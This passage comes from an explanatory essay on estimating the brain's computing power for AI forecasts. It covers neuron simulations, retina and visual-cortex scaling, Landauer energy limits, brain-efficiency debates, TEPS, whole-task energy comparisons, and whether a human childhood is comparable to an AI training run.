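Another test is to simulate a whole nervous system and see whether it behaves like the animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that acted like a real one in a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who worked on the OpenWorm simulation project, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

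Computing power wasn't the main obstacle to simulating the worm C. elegans. A Hodgkin–Huxley model of all 302 neurons would need about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, and a V100 can do more than 100,000 times that. But a map of connections leaves out much of what a modeller needs, such as the strength of each synapse. The failure to simulate the worm is therefore poor evidence that a synaptic event takes more than 100 FLOP, though it is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that it takes less. With a working simulation, researchers could have found out how much detail a model needs by removing one detail after another until the simulated worm stopped behaving normally.

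Researchers have come closer to this with smaller circuits. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that drive its muscles, and a Hodgkin–Huxley model with no dendrites can reproduce them. In one study, modellers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron circuit of this kind and found that very different synapse strengths could produce nearly the same rhythm. A simulation that only has to maintain the rhythm can therefore get many details wrong. But Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological mechanisms also let it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models can't do.

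A locust neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions seems to use its dendrites and cell body to perform a few mathematical operations, including a multiplication and a logarithm. Simulating the currents involved takes far more arithmetic than doing those operations directly. Once scientists know what a circuit is for, they can often replace it with something that takes much less computation, but they don't know this for most of the human brain.

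### Scaling up from the retina or visual cortex

The other main way to estimate the brain's FLOP/s, without considering synapses, is to take a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, count the machine's operations, and scale up to the whole brain.

Moravec used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the rest of the brain. From his work on robot vision, he reckoned that a computer needed about 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement in a small patch of an image. He allowed ten detections per second for each fibre, because people can't distinguish separate images that arrive faster than that. This gives

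10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations per second.

In 2008 Moravec put the brain at about 75,000 times the retina's weight and rounded this to 100,000. Scaling up his estimate for the retina by that ratio gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain, ten times his figure in *Mind Children*. This is between 0.1 and 10 calculations per synaptic event, which is close to Cotra's answer although the method is very different.

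The agreement may be partly luck. The retina does more than detect edges and movement, such as adjusting to changes in brightness and anticipating where a moving object will be. Newer models are built to predict the spikes themselves and need far more computation. A network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on salamander retinas in 2019 predicted spikes with a correlation above 0.7, compared with about 0.8 between the retina's own responses to a repeated image. Carlsmith estimates that covering a human retina would take about 10^13 FLOP/s with this network and 10^14 with another group's. Those estimates depend on how many cells can share one network. He assumed 2,500 for the salamander model. With ten, roughly the number in a typical experiment, the computation per cell would be about 200 times higher.

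It is also not obvious how to scale up from the retina to the whole brain. The brain has up to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but up to a million times as many synapses. Depending on which of these or other measures is used, Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and the newer networks give 10^16 to 10^20. The retina is also unusual because signals pass through it mostly in one direction and it probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain.

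The visual cortex is more like the rest of the brain, but scientists know less about what it does. Carlsmith compared it with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the program would need 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. For his middle estimate, he assumed that this kind of classification takes up 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's, and that a program as good as a person would need 100 times as much computation. That gives

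10^10 × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

With other assumptions he got between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17, almost the same as his range from synapses. He admits that he made up the main inputs. Nobody knows what share of the visual cortex classifies pictures, and the question may not have an answer, because the same cells do several things at once. In mice, for example, neurons that respond to images also respond to the animal's own movements. The estimate also depends on the task chosen, since a program that locates every object in a picture can need 300 times as many FLOP as one that only names the main object.

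These estimates make it a little less likely that the synapse count is far too low, since a machine can do something like a fraction of the brain's work with a modest number of FLOP. They can't show whether a synaptic event is worth 1 FLOP or 100.

### Does a gas perform FLOP?

Even a correct FLOP figure for a synaptic event might not mean that the brain performs FLOP. Jacob Cannell argued in an essay that the brain is a highly efficient computer and that it carries out very roughly 10^15 synaptic operations per second. In a debate over the essay, a critic gave the example of a container of gas. Even if a computer needed at least 10^15 FLOP/s to simulate the gas particles in real time, whatever program it ran, the critic argued, it wouldn't follow that the particles perform 10^15 FLOP/s.

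The critic argued that a FLOP/s rating describes what a whole machine can do with any numbers its user supplies, and nobody can use a gas or a brain's synapses that way. A synapse may do something that looks like multiplication or addition, but the critic thought no one had yet shown that human thought needs any particular number of those operations.

Cannell answered that the same argument would prove that a graphics chip doesn't compute. A chip is also just matter obeying physical laws, and it performs arithmetic only because people can match its physical states to numbers. He also denied that a device has to be reprogrammable to count as computing. Engineers often build chips wired for a single calculation, and these are more efficient than general-purpose chips. In his view, the brain is like one of these, except that it can rewire itself by growing and shrinking synapses. He said that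 how much of the brain's activity is useful is a question about software. People still quote a chip's rating of 10^15 operations per second even when the program it runs is wasteful.

Cannell argues persuasively that synapses are more like a computer than gas particles are, because they combine signals in ways that help an animal see and move, and artificial networks do useful work with similar operations. But his comparison with special-purpose chips doesn't justify a fixed number of FLOP per synaptic event. A chip built only to decode video might do the work of a general-purpose chip running at 10^12 FLOP/s, but only for decoding video. The number of FLOP per synaptic event likewise depends on the task, as the example of mental multiplication shows.

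So the gas example refutes the claim that one synaptic event equals a fixed number of FLOP, but not the claim that some number of FLOP is enough. The example itself assumes a claim of the second kind, that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to simulate the gas.

How much this harms a forecast depends on what the machine has to do. Finding the position of every particle in a gas requires the full simulation. The pressure of an ordinary gas takes only three FLOP to calculate, because it is the number of particles times the temperature times a constant, divided by the volume. If thinking depends on what individual synapses do, as the particles' positions depend on each collision, an estimate based on synaptic events may be close to what AI developers will need. If thinking is more like pressure, the estimate could be too high by many orders of magnitude.

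## Whether energy use and architecture undermine the comparison

Anyone who assigns FLOP to a synaptic event has to choose which details of a neuron to reproduce. A limit based on energy avoids that choice, because physics restricts how much information any device can erase per second on the roughly 20 watts that a brain uses.

### From 20 watts to a ceiling on FLOP/s

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information costs energy. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without checking. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so it has become more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall, so the computer has to make its surroundings more disordered by giving off heat. The least energy it can release per erased bit, called the Landauer limit, is

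E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A watt is one joule per second, so a brain that spent all its energy on erasing bits could erase

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Sandberg gave a higher figure, 1.6 × 10^22, in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), because he put the limit at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. That value is probably a mistake, since the formula gives it with the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) also puts the limit at 3 × 10^-21 joules.

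The number of bits an ordinary computer erases is easy to convert into FLOP. A FLOP takes two numbers and produces one, so the computer erases at least one number's worth of bits unless it saves an input. With 8-bit numbers, 7 × 10^21 erasures per second allow at most about 10^21 FLOP/s. Existing multiplier circuits also erase intermediate results, about 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

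Carlsmith calculates both ceilings but doesn't think they automatically apply to a brain, because it doesn't perform standard FLOP. He illustrates this by extending his bridge example. If every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds, we can infer that 100,000 bricks are enough, but only if the old bridge is made of brick.

In theory, a computer can do any calculation while erasing almost nothing. A program that multiplies 6 by 7 and keeps only the answer has lost information, because 42 is also 2 × 21. If it keeps the 6 as well, it can work backwards to the 7, and it has erased nothing. A brain that computed like this could do more useful work than the ceiling allows. To rule that out, one has to assume that

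- a minimal useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, or at least uses as much energy as erasing one, and
- one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation.

Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted, Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, expected both to be true. Riedel pointed out that someone dodging a rock has to reduce the light from trillions of photons to a single answer, left or right, and discard the rest. Christiano was less sure about erasure. He said that if evolution had access to useful operations that erase nothing, brains might have relied on them from the start.

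The evidence about energy is stronger. One spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the Landauer limit. Even a single molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, releases about 36 times the limit, and Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, so if he is right, it can do the equivalent of at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Neurons are also large, warm and noisy, and they rely on diffusion, all of which makes it harder to compute while releasing almost no heat. But some biological processes come close to the limit, such as protein assembly, which uses only about ten times the minimum energy. Michael Frank, who works on low-dissipation computers, thought it possible that the brain also computes with such a process.

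Carlsmith concludes that the brain's tasks very probably require no more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but he doesn't consider the method airtight. The arguments that persuade him concern how much energy neurons use and hardly depend on Landauer's principle.

The ceiling is millions of times higher than the usual estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, so it excludes only extreme possibilities. Sandberg considered one of them, a brain in which every synapse does as much arithmetic as a Hodgkin–Huxley model, about 1.2 million FLOP/s. With 8,000 synapses on each of 10^11 neurons, that comes to about 10^21 FLOP/s. If each FLOP erased eight bits, the total would be slightly over the Landauer limit. A computer might need that much arithmetic to simulate the brain in such detail, but the brain couldn't be doing that arithmetic the way a digital chip does.

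### How wasteful are neurons?

Yudkowsky claims in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows at its temperature. After a spike, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of its membrane. He contrasts the brain with ATP synthase, an enzyme that is close to 100 percent efficient and has existed for over 1.5 billion years. He infers that the brain's software, which is much younger than neurons, can't be even 1 percent efficient.

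Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the practical limit for a computer of its size. He points out that the Landauer limit, 0.0185 electronvolts at body temperature, is enough energy only for a bit that is wrong half the time or takes infinitely long to change. A usable bit needs about 0.1 to 1 electronvolt. He calculates that sending signals through the brain's wiring takes at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

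Cannell gets a similar figure for synapses. A synapse works by letting charged particles through a membrane, and their random behaviour makes the result imprecise. He estimates that a multiplication with 8-bit precision needs about 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each, or 10,000 electronvolts in total. This is about half a million times the Landauer limit. Cannell therefore thinks a synapse this precise has to use almost exactly the multiple of the limit that Yudkowsky treats as waste.

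Whether a synapse needs that much depends on how precise it has to be. Noise grows with the square root of the number of particles, so each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many particles. Five bits, close to what neuroscientists have measured at some synapses, would need only about 1,000. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than eight bits, but he expects the most precise ones to dominate the average.

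Cannell's estimate for the brain's wiring is more doubtful. It assumes that sending one bit one nanometre takes at least roughly 10^-19 joules at ordinary chip voltages. A copper Ethernet cable can carry 10 billion bits a second in each direction over 100 metres, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 20 to 50 times less energy per bit per nanometre than he assumes, so his figure can't be a minimum for all wires, although such a cable is far too thick for a brain. Few people seem to have checked the essay in detail. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* calls it impressive, but says the prize's organiser couldn't tell whether it was correct.

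*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain's energy use even closer to the limit, at 1.26 times the minimum. It estimates that the brain performs about 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers and uses roughly 3 watts for computing and communication, and it assumes that each FLOP erases 128 bits. If the brain instead performed 10^15 FLOP/s and erased 16 bits per FLOP, the same 3 watts would be about 60,000 times the minimum. The apparent efficiency depends on the FLOP estimate, so it can't be used to check that estimate.

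Yudkowsky and Cannell are also discussing only one of the two quantities that determine how much energy a task takes:

energy per task = energy per operation × operations per task.

A forecast of compute depends on how many operations the brain performs, not on how close the energy used per operation is to the Landauer limit. A chip can use very little energy per operation and still run a very inefficient program, and Cannell says his essay doesn't directly address the brain's software. A brain that wastes energy could also still perform as many operations as people have estimated. If a 20-watt brain uses half a million times the limit for each one-bit operation, it performs about 10^16 of them per second, which is compatible with Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

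The brain's energy efficiency is mainly evidence about how far hardware could improve after AI matches the brain. Cannell reasons that if the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after that point. If the brain is already near the limit, chips have much less room to improve. Neither case shows how much compute the first such AI would need, and its developers can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts.

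### Memory and communication

A synapse stores its weight where it uses it. Most computers keep a network's weights in separate memory and move them to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Cannell estimates that for a brain-sized network, moving 10^15 bits over the 3 centimetres between a graphics chip and its memory would take about 3,000 joules. Doing so 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain has to send only its neurons' signals over such distances, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses.

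A count of FLOP leaves out memory. Cannell estimates that a single graphics chip from 2021 could do a brain's arithmetic in real time, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Storing the network would take about 1,000 chips, which could then run about 1,000 copies of it at once, because each weight fetched from memory can serve every copy. Developers can reuse weights in a similar way during training, by applying each one to many pieces of text before fetching the next.

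Carlsmith compares a brain with a V100 chip on several resources besides FLOP/s. He uses Christiano's rough estimates for communication and assumes one byte of memory per synapse.

| Resource | V100 | Brain | Brain ÷ V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-distance communication | 10^12 bytes/s | 10^11 bytes/s | 0.1 |
| Long-distance communication | 3 × 10^11 bytes/s | 10^9 bytes/s | 0.003 |
| Memory | 3 × 10^10 bytes | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 3,000 to 30,000 |
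| Power | 300 W | 20 W | 0.07 |

Christiano suggested estimating the brain's computation from its communication. If a good designer balances the two, and the brain communicates less than a V100 GPU, then it probably also computes no more than a V100, or at most 10^14 FLOP/s. But the same reasoning applied to memory suggests that the brain is equivalent to thousands of V100s, or at least 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith hadn't checked the communication figures and gave this method little weight.

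### Slow, noisy neurons and fast, exact chips

A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip goes through about a billion steps a second. Yudkowsky cites neuroscientists' "100-step rule", under which any task a brain can do on the timescale of perception must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for its neurons' slowness by doing a huge number of things at once.

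A fast serial machine can simulate a slow parallel one more easily than the reverse. A machine that performs 1,000 additions a second, one after another, can do the work of 1,000 machines that each perform one a second. But if each of 1,000 additions needs the result of the one before, the slow machines take 1,000 seconds, however they share the work.

A machine that can take only a few steps in a row may have to use a more wasteful method. Someone who has to multiply any pair of two-digit numbers in a single step needs a memorised table of 8,100 answers. With a few more steps, the usual 10-by-10 table and some addition are enough. If brains use the equivalent of the larger table for some tasks, a count of synaptic events overstates the number of operations a chip would need. Yudkowsky is so confident that a machine could match a mind with fewer operations than a brain uses partly because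 a chip can do a billion operations in a row each second.

Cannell objects that this ignores the time it takes to fetch data. A purely serial computer 10 centimetres across would manage only a few billion operations a second if it had to look up values all over its memory. He calculates that a fully parallel device of that size could in principle do up to 10^16 times as much. He also thinks the brain is slow because running faster would take more energy. By his estimate, a similar machine that ran a thousand times faster would use 10 kilowatts instead of 10 watts.

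This is a strong argument for parallel hardware when a task needs a large memory. It doesn't show that thinking always needs a large memory, or that 100 steps is the best length for every mental task. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for tasks such as long calculations, where a few extra steps replace a lot of stored knowledge. It is weaker for recognising a face, which may require many stored features however fast the machine is.

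A chip needs only a random number to imitate an unreliable synapse. Neurons could probably add two 16-bit numbers exactly, but Yudkowsky expects them to need more synapses than a chip needs transistors, because they would have to correct for their own noise.

However, the brain's physics may sometimes have the advantage. Two electric currents add together simply by meeting in a wire. According to figures Carlsmith takes from Sarpeshkar, multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 4 to 8 transistors if currents represent the numbers, but about 3,000 in a digital circuit. This difference would affect energy use, but a FLOP count doesn't show it because the digital multiplication still counts as one operation.

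These asymmetries are a serious problem for a fixed conversion rate. Converting a distance from miles to kilometres and back gives the original number, but if we count each synaptic event as ten FLOP, performing those ten FLOP exactly would probably take far more than one synaptic event. A loose bound needs only the conversion from brains to chips. That direction often takes fewer resources than the reverse, although it can take many if a chip has to reproduce continuous chemistry that occurs naturally in neurons.

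### Counting traversed edges

If moving information is the main difficulty, FLOP may be the wrong unit. *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's future, proposes traversed edges per second (TEPS) instead. The unit comes from a supercomputer test. The computer receives a large random graph, a set of points joined by lines called edges, and searches outward from one point until it has followed every edge. This takes little arithmetic but requires moving a lot of data.

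To apply this to a brain, AI Impacts treats neurons as points, synapses as edges, and each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversal:

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

In November 2014 the record for a computer was 2.3 × 10^13, already within this range. The test doesn't match the brain exactly, because points in its graphs have about 32 connections on average, while neurons have thousands. Many of the brain's connections may also be short, which would make them easier to traverse than the edges of a random graph.

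AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* then converts this figure back into FLOP/s. Across eight supercomputers, the median was 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If brains have the same ratio, then

(0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14) ÷ (1.9 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

This estimate starts from the same count of synaptic events as Carlsmith's 10^15, so it isn't independent support for a figure somewhat above his. The conversion only assigns about 530 FLOP to each event, more than five times the top of Carlsmith's range. That number comes from how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in eight machines. If the machines had twice as much arithmetic for the same communication, the estimate for the brain would double, though nothing about brains had changed. AI Impacts hadn't investigated whether the ratio holds for brains. TEPS are therefore more useful as a separate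 requirement, roughly the least communication a computer would need to simulate every spike, than as a way to estimate FLOP/s.

### Comparing whole tasks

Another option is to compare the energy a person and a machine each use to complete the same task, rather than counting operations. The International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, gives contestants nine hours for six problems. At 20 watts, a contestant's brain uses 180 watt-hours in that time.

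The contestant's brain would have used most of that energy anyway. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues reviewed studies of the brain's energy use and concluded that the brain uses only about 5 percent more energy on demanding tasks than at rest. By that estimate, the exam adds about 9 watt-hours to what the contestant's brain would have used at rest.

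The energy use of AI models varies even more. Fortune (2025) reported tests in which researchers gave several models the same prompts on the same hardware, from a Super Bowl question to complex maths problems. One of Microsoft's Phi 4 models used about 18 watt-hours with its reasoning mode off and 9,462 with it on, roughly 500 times as much. *Energy Use per AI Inference Task* (Laurent, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research estimate of 0.31 watt-hours for a typical chatbot query and about 3.9 for one needing long reasoning. Laurent warns that published figures differ partly because some cover only the chip and others a whole data centre, including cooling.

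If a model could solve each of the six Olympiad problems with one long-reasoning reply, at 3.9 watt-hours per reply, it would use about 23 watt-hours. The contestant uses 180 watt-hours if the resting brain is counted and 9 if it isn't, so which of them is more efficient depends on that choice. The comparison is only illustrative, because Olympiad problems may take much more reasoning than the queries on which the 3.9 watt-hour figure is based.

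Anand S (2026), in *LLMs are as energy-efficient as brains*, made a similar estimate for office work. He estimated that a typical task from GDPval, a test of professional assignments, takes a person about seven hours and 135 watt-hours of brain energy, while leading AI agents use 50 to 500 watt-hours. His figure for the person includes all the energy the brain uses in those hours. Counting only the extra energy used for the task would reduce that figure about twentyfold.

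The choice of measure can also hide a difference in speed. Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025) divides a model's average accuracy by its average power draw. Two equally accurate systems that each draw 100 watts get the same score, even if one takes ten times as long and so uses ten times the energy.

Whole-task comparisons of energy use don't require deciding how much computation a synaptic event counts as, and they can show whether an existing machine uses more or less energy than a person doing the same job. They can't be made for tasks that no machine can do yet, which are the ones forecasters care about. They also count only the energy used during the task, leaving out the energy used to train the model and the energy the person used while growing up.

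## Whether a childhood is comparable with a training run

A comparison based on the nine hours of a Mathematical Olympiad exam leaves out all the learning contestants have done since birth. The lifetime anchor is meant to include that learning, and is 10^24 FLOP before any corrections. According to Epoch AI, anyone who uses that figure to estimate training compute should expect machine learning to be about as efficient as human learning.

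A shared unit isn't enough to make it likely that a childhood's computation is a good guide to a training run's. A bakery's energy use and a taxi's can be measured in the same unit, but one is a poor predictor of the other. A childhood would be a good guide to a training run if brains and AI models changed their connections by similar rules, began from similar starting points, learned for similar purposes and had similar data.

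### Which connections to change

When a network makes a mistake, something has to determine which of its many connections to change, and by how much. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. AI developers solve it with backpropagation, the method that computes the derivatives in the backward pass. Suppose a signal x passes through three connections in a row, so that the output is y = w₃ × w₂ × w₁ × x. If L is the loss, the chain rule of calculus gives

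∂L/∂w₁ = (∂L/∂y) × w₃ × w₂ × x.

A program starts with the error at the output, multiplies it by w₃ and then by w₂, and so works back to the connection it will adjust.

Few neuroscientists think neurons literally do this. Adjusting w₁ would require information about w₂ and w₃, but a chemical synapse carries signals in only one direction. The brain would need a second set of connections running backward, with strengths that exactly matched the forward ones. A computer also finishes its forward pass before it starts the backward pass, and it stores the activity of every artificial neuron so that those values stay fixed while it calculates the corrections. In living animals, however, learning signals strongly influence what neurons are doing, according to *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*.

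The need for matching strengths was the easiest of these problems to remove. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) sent the errors back through random weights and found that these could still carry useful teaching signals across several layers. This takes the same arithmetic as backpropagation, about 4 FLOP per weight on top of the 2 for running the network. If the brain learns this way, learning adds only a few FLOP per synaptic event.

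Another proposal has no separate error signals. Feedback connections would push neurons toward the activity that would have given a better answer, and each synapse would change according to the difference between the activity before and after the push. If one sweep of feedback is enough, this takes about as much computation as backpropagation. The model of cortical error neurons mentioned above learns continuously, without separate phases, and its feedback strength can be adjusted. It behaves much like backpropagation when feedback is weak, but strong feedback moves the neurons close to a target pattern before the synapses change.

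Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that the brain does something like the strong version, which they call prospective configuration. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation would weaken the connections between the sight of the river and the sound. The smell depends on some of the same connections, so the bear would also expect less salmon next time. In prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into a pattern that fits what the bear smelled and didn't hear, and the synapses then change to reinforce that whole pattern. The connections to the smell grow stronger to compensate for the weakening of those it shares with the sound.

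In simulations, networks trained with this rule needed fewer examples than those trained with backpropagation, forgot less when alternating between two tasks, and performed better when the experimenters kept changing which label went with which picture. The advantage was largest when, like an animal, the network had to learn from each experience as it happened. But the main networks had only 32 units in each hidden layer, so the results don't show that the rule would do better at the size of a language model. Song and colleagues also used the rule to reproduce results from experiments on people and animals that backpropagation couldn't reproduce in the same small networks. Earlier researchers had explained some of those results with more abstract statistical models, so the evidence for this mechanism is indirect.

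The settling takes a lot of computation on an ordinary chip. At each step, the program uses every weight once to predict the next layer's activity and once to pass the errors back, which takes about 4 FLOP per weight. Settling took around 60 steps in most of the tasks, so learning from one experience takes roughly 240 FLOP per weight, compared with 6 for backpropagation. A later variant that changes the weights at every step is about as fast as backpropagation, and analog hardware, in which currents settle by themselves, might be faster.

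Adding those 240 FLOP to the brain's total would count the same computation twice, because neurons settle into a new pattern by sending spikes, and the usual counts of synaptic events already include every spike. If the brain uses this rule, its lifetime total stays roughly the same, but it does more computation per experience and needs fewer experiences.

Learning would take the least computation if the brain broadcast a single signal, such as "better than expected", to all its neurons. Each synapse would then need hardly any extra computation, but the brain would need a great many experiences to separate the effect of one synapse from the effects of all the others. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* reports signals that differ from neuron to neuron, which a rule that learns from fewer experiences would need. In this kind of task,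 recorded neurons control a device, so the experimenters know which neurons affect the outcome. Delivering one such signal per neuron adds little computation per synapse, because a neuron has thousands of synapses. According to the paper, it is still unknown how the brain solves credit assignment, the problem of identifying which neurons and synapses contributed to an outcome.

None of these rules requires much more than Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event, if the settling spikes are counted as events. But the rules differ greatly in how much a learner gets from each experience, so two learners could each use 10^24 FLOP and end up with very different abilities.

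### A genome too small for the wiring

Brains and AI models also begin in different states. Training usually starts from random weights, but a colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice even inherit the design of their burrows. Pups raised by a mother of another species grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. He then asks how it could fit. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and at least 10^14 connections. To specify one connection, the genome would have to pick out a target among 10^11 neurons, which takes log₂(10^11) ≈ 37 bits. The full wiring diagram would therefore need

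10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

The human genome holds only about 6 × 10^9 bits, roughly 600,000 times too few to specify which neurons in the brain connect to which. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* holds about 200 million bits, far more than the roughly 90,000 needed for a table of the connections among its 302 neurons.

Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck, and concludes that the human genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size, and the cortex does seem to repeat similar modules many times. He thinks the limit may be useful, because a genome that can't store every detail has to keep whatever works in many situations. Lungfish have a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so evolution could apparently have given us a larger one.

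Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea on artificial networks. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, and trained a second network, the "genome", to generate those weights. The genome network received the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. It had about 2,000 parameters, 322 times fewer than the digit network. A digit network with the generated weights got 94 percent of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 10 percent for a random network and 98 percent for a fully trained one. With 1,038-fold compression, it still got 79 percent right.

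So a small set of rules can carry a specific skill, at least a simple one. But 1,038 is far below 600,000, and recognising digits is much simpler than what babies do. The attempt to pass on something more general had mixed results. Rules from the digit task slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. The first two layers of a network trained on a harder set of images did help another network learn to read house numbers, and they helped more when they had gone through the bottleneck than when they were copied directly.

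### Training, fine-tuning or neither

Whether 10^24 FLOP is a sensible figure for training depends on what the genome corresponds to in AI development.

| A childhood is like | The genome is like | What happens to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | The program and network design | It stands |
| Training with a head start | A partly trained network | It rises, by an unknown factor |
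| Fine-tuning | A finished set of weights | It covers only the last, small part of training |
| Using a trained model | A learned ability to learn | It is running compute, not training compute |

The case for comparing a childhood to training from scratch is that the genome is too small to specify most of what the synapses can store. At 4.7 bits per synapse, 10^14 synapses hold about 5 × 10^14 bits, and the genome could supply only about 0.001 percent of that. Chance probably sets some of the rest during development, but a lot of it presumably comes from experience. One could also leave out evolution's work as research and development, since developers don't count the compute used for earlier experiments as part of a training run.

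But the number of bits is a poor measure of how useful they are. Zador gives the example of a rule for wiring a network that fits in a sentence but takes enormous computation to follow: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it best. A genome could likewise contain a few discoveries about how to learn that evolution found only after a very long search.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little more, usually for a narrower purpose. If childhood is like that, then 10^24 FLOP is a poor estimate of the compute needed to train from random weights, because most of the training came earlier. But the comparison is flawed because a fine-tuned model inherits all its weights. Kimi K2 has about a trillion, which would fill a terabyte at one byte each, more than a thousand times what the human genome can hold. Zador likewise distinguishes inherited rules from transfer learning,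 in which developers reuse most or all of a network's connections for a related task.

A head start is a better description of the experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues. To their surprise, the compressed networks didn't learn any faster on the harder images. They followed the same learning curve as a blank network, from a point further along it. If babies are like this, and a childhood covers a fraction f of the learning that a blank network would need, then

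compute from scratch = 10^24 ÷ f.

If a newborn is already halfway to an adult's abilities, f is one half and the figure only doubles. If f is one in a thousand, the figure becomes 10^27 FLOP, the same as Cotra's first correction gives, which was partly meant to allow for babies' inborn knowledge. Nobody has measured f, and it probably differs between walking, recognising faces and doing algebra.

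The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the lifetime anchor. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of optimisation and learning as an inner loop, which runs within one lifetime. If the outer loop produced the ability to learn, its nearest counterpart in AI is the training run, and a childhood is closer to what a trained language model does when it picks up a new task from examples in its prompt. The 10^24 FLOP would then be the compute for using the system once, and the training compute would have to be estimated from evolution. The comparison isn't exact, because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, while childhood changes synapses permanently.

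Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would describe the training of artificial networks about as well as "supervised learning" does, since a network has to acquire both what an animal inherits and what it learns. A childhood is therefore too small a counterpart for a training run. How much too small is unclear, because developers build some of what an animal would inherit into the network's design. For example, they design image networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the image, an approach based partly on the visual cortex.

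### Learning for different purposes

In its main phase of training, a language model has a single objective, predicting the next token. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* proposes that the brain also reduces errors of some kind, but that it has mechanisms for choosing which ones, and that evolution has tuned these mechanisms to the animal's needs. A baby might benefit from one signal that draws its attention to faces and another that rewards it for keeping its balance.

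This affects the lifetime figure in both directions. A large part of a child's 10^24 FLOP goes into vision, movement, balance and digestion, and a model that only does office work can skip much of it. But a model that predicts text from the whole internet has to learn chemistry, case law and dozens of languages, which no child does, because all of these help it predict the next word. If the model only had to know what one competent adult knows, it might need less training.

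Children also influence what they learn from. As *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* notes, critics of the comparison point out that children learn through social interaction, with feedback as they go, while models learn patterns in fixed text. A two-year-old who points at a dog and says "cat" will probably hear the right word within seconds.

### Words, games and pictures

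Children hear about 50 million words by the age of five, according to a review by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. Other estimates are about half that. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* gives a figure of up to about 5 million words a year, and *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* gives 10 million for the first two years. So 100 million words is a generous allowance for learning a first language.

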